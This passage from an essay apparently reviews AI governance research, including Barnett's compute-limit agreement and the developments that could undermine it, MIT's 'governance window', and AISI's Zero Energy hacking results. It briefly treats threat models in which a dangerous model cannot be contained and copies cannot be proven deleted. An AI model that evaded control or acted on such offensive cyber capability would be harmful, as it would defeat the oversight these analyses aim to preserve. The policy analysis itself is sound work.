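Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less willing to rely on defence. In *The Closing Window* he asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check that other countries do the same.

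The paper describes 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable, including chip smuggling, training spread across many small sites, and political dependence on AI. Barnett rates further algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and this progress forces governments to lower the limit and watch smaller groups of chips. For example, two eight-chip servers running for a year can do about a tenth as much computing as the largest British grant. At the middle rate, they could train a model like Astra around the end of 2030, only a year after the grant could.

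The two main assumptions in Barnett's argument are that models trained below the limit are not dangerous and that governments cannot contain a dangerous model once it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett also says that these measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance.

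The paper covers catastrophic risks broadly, including AI that could automate AI research. It treats danger as a fixed threshold and doesn't account for defenders improving over time. That is reasonable for a model that nobody can control, but too pessimistic for software flaws that people can fix. However, the cyber results fit Barnett's argument for acting early, which is that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for much longer, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

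Gundlach and colleagues at MIT describe a different "governance window", the period before the performance gap between large and small developers narrows. While the gap is wide, regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. A small group can also gather power during this period.

This argument leads to nearly the opposite advice from Barnett's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could gain time for research by investing heavily to get further ahead, while Barnett would rather governments prepare to stop the leaders.

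The MIT paper makes an exception to its model for contests between opponents, and the Zero Energy results fit that exception. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, while GPT-6 Astra, released only months later, solved it every time it finished a run. If the model did hold for hacking, defenders could have models three years newer than the attackers' and still find little that the attackers' models missed.

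That favours whoever has the newest model, but Zero Energy measured attacks on a network without active defences, so it did not show how well a new model defends a network against an older one. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which would give more direct evidence on whether a defender's newer model makes up for slow repairs.
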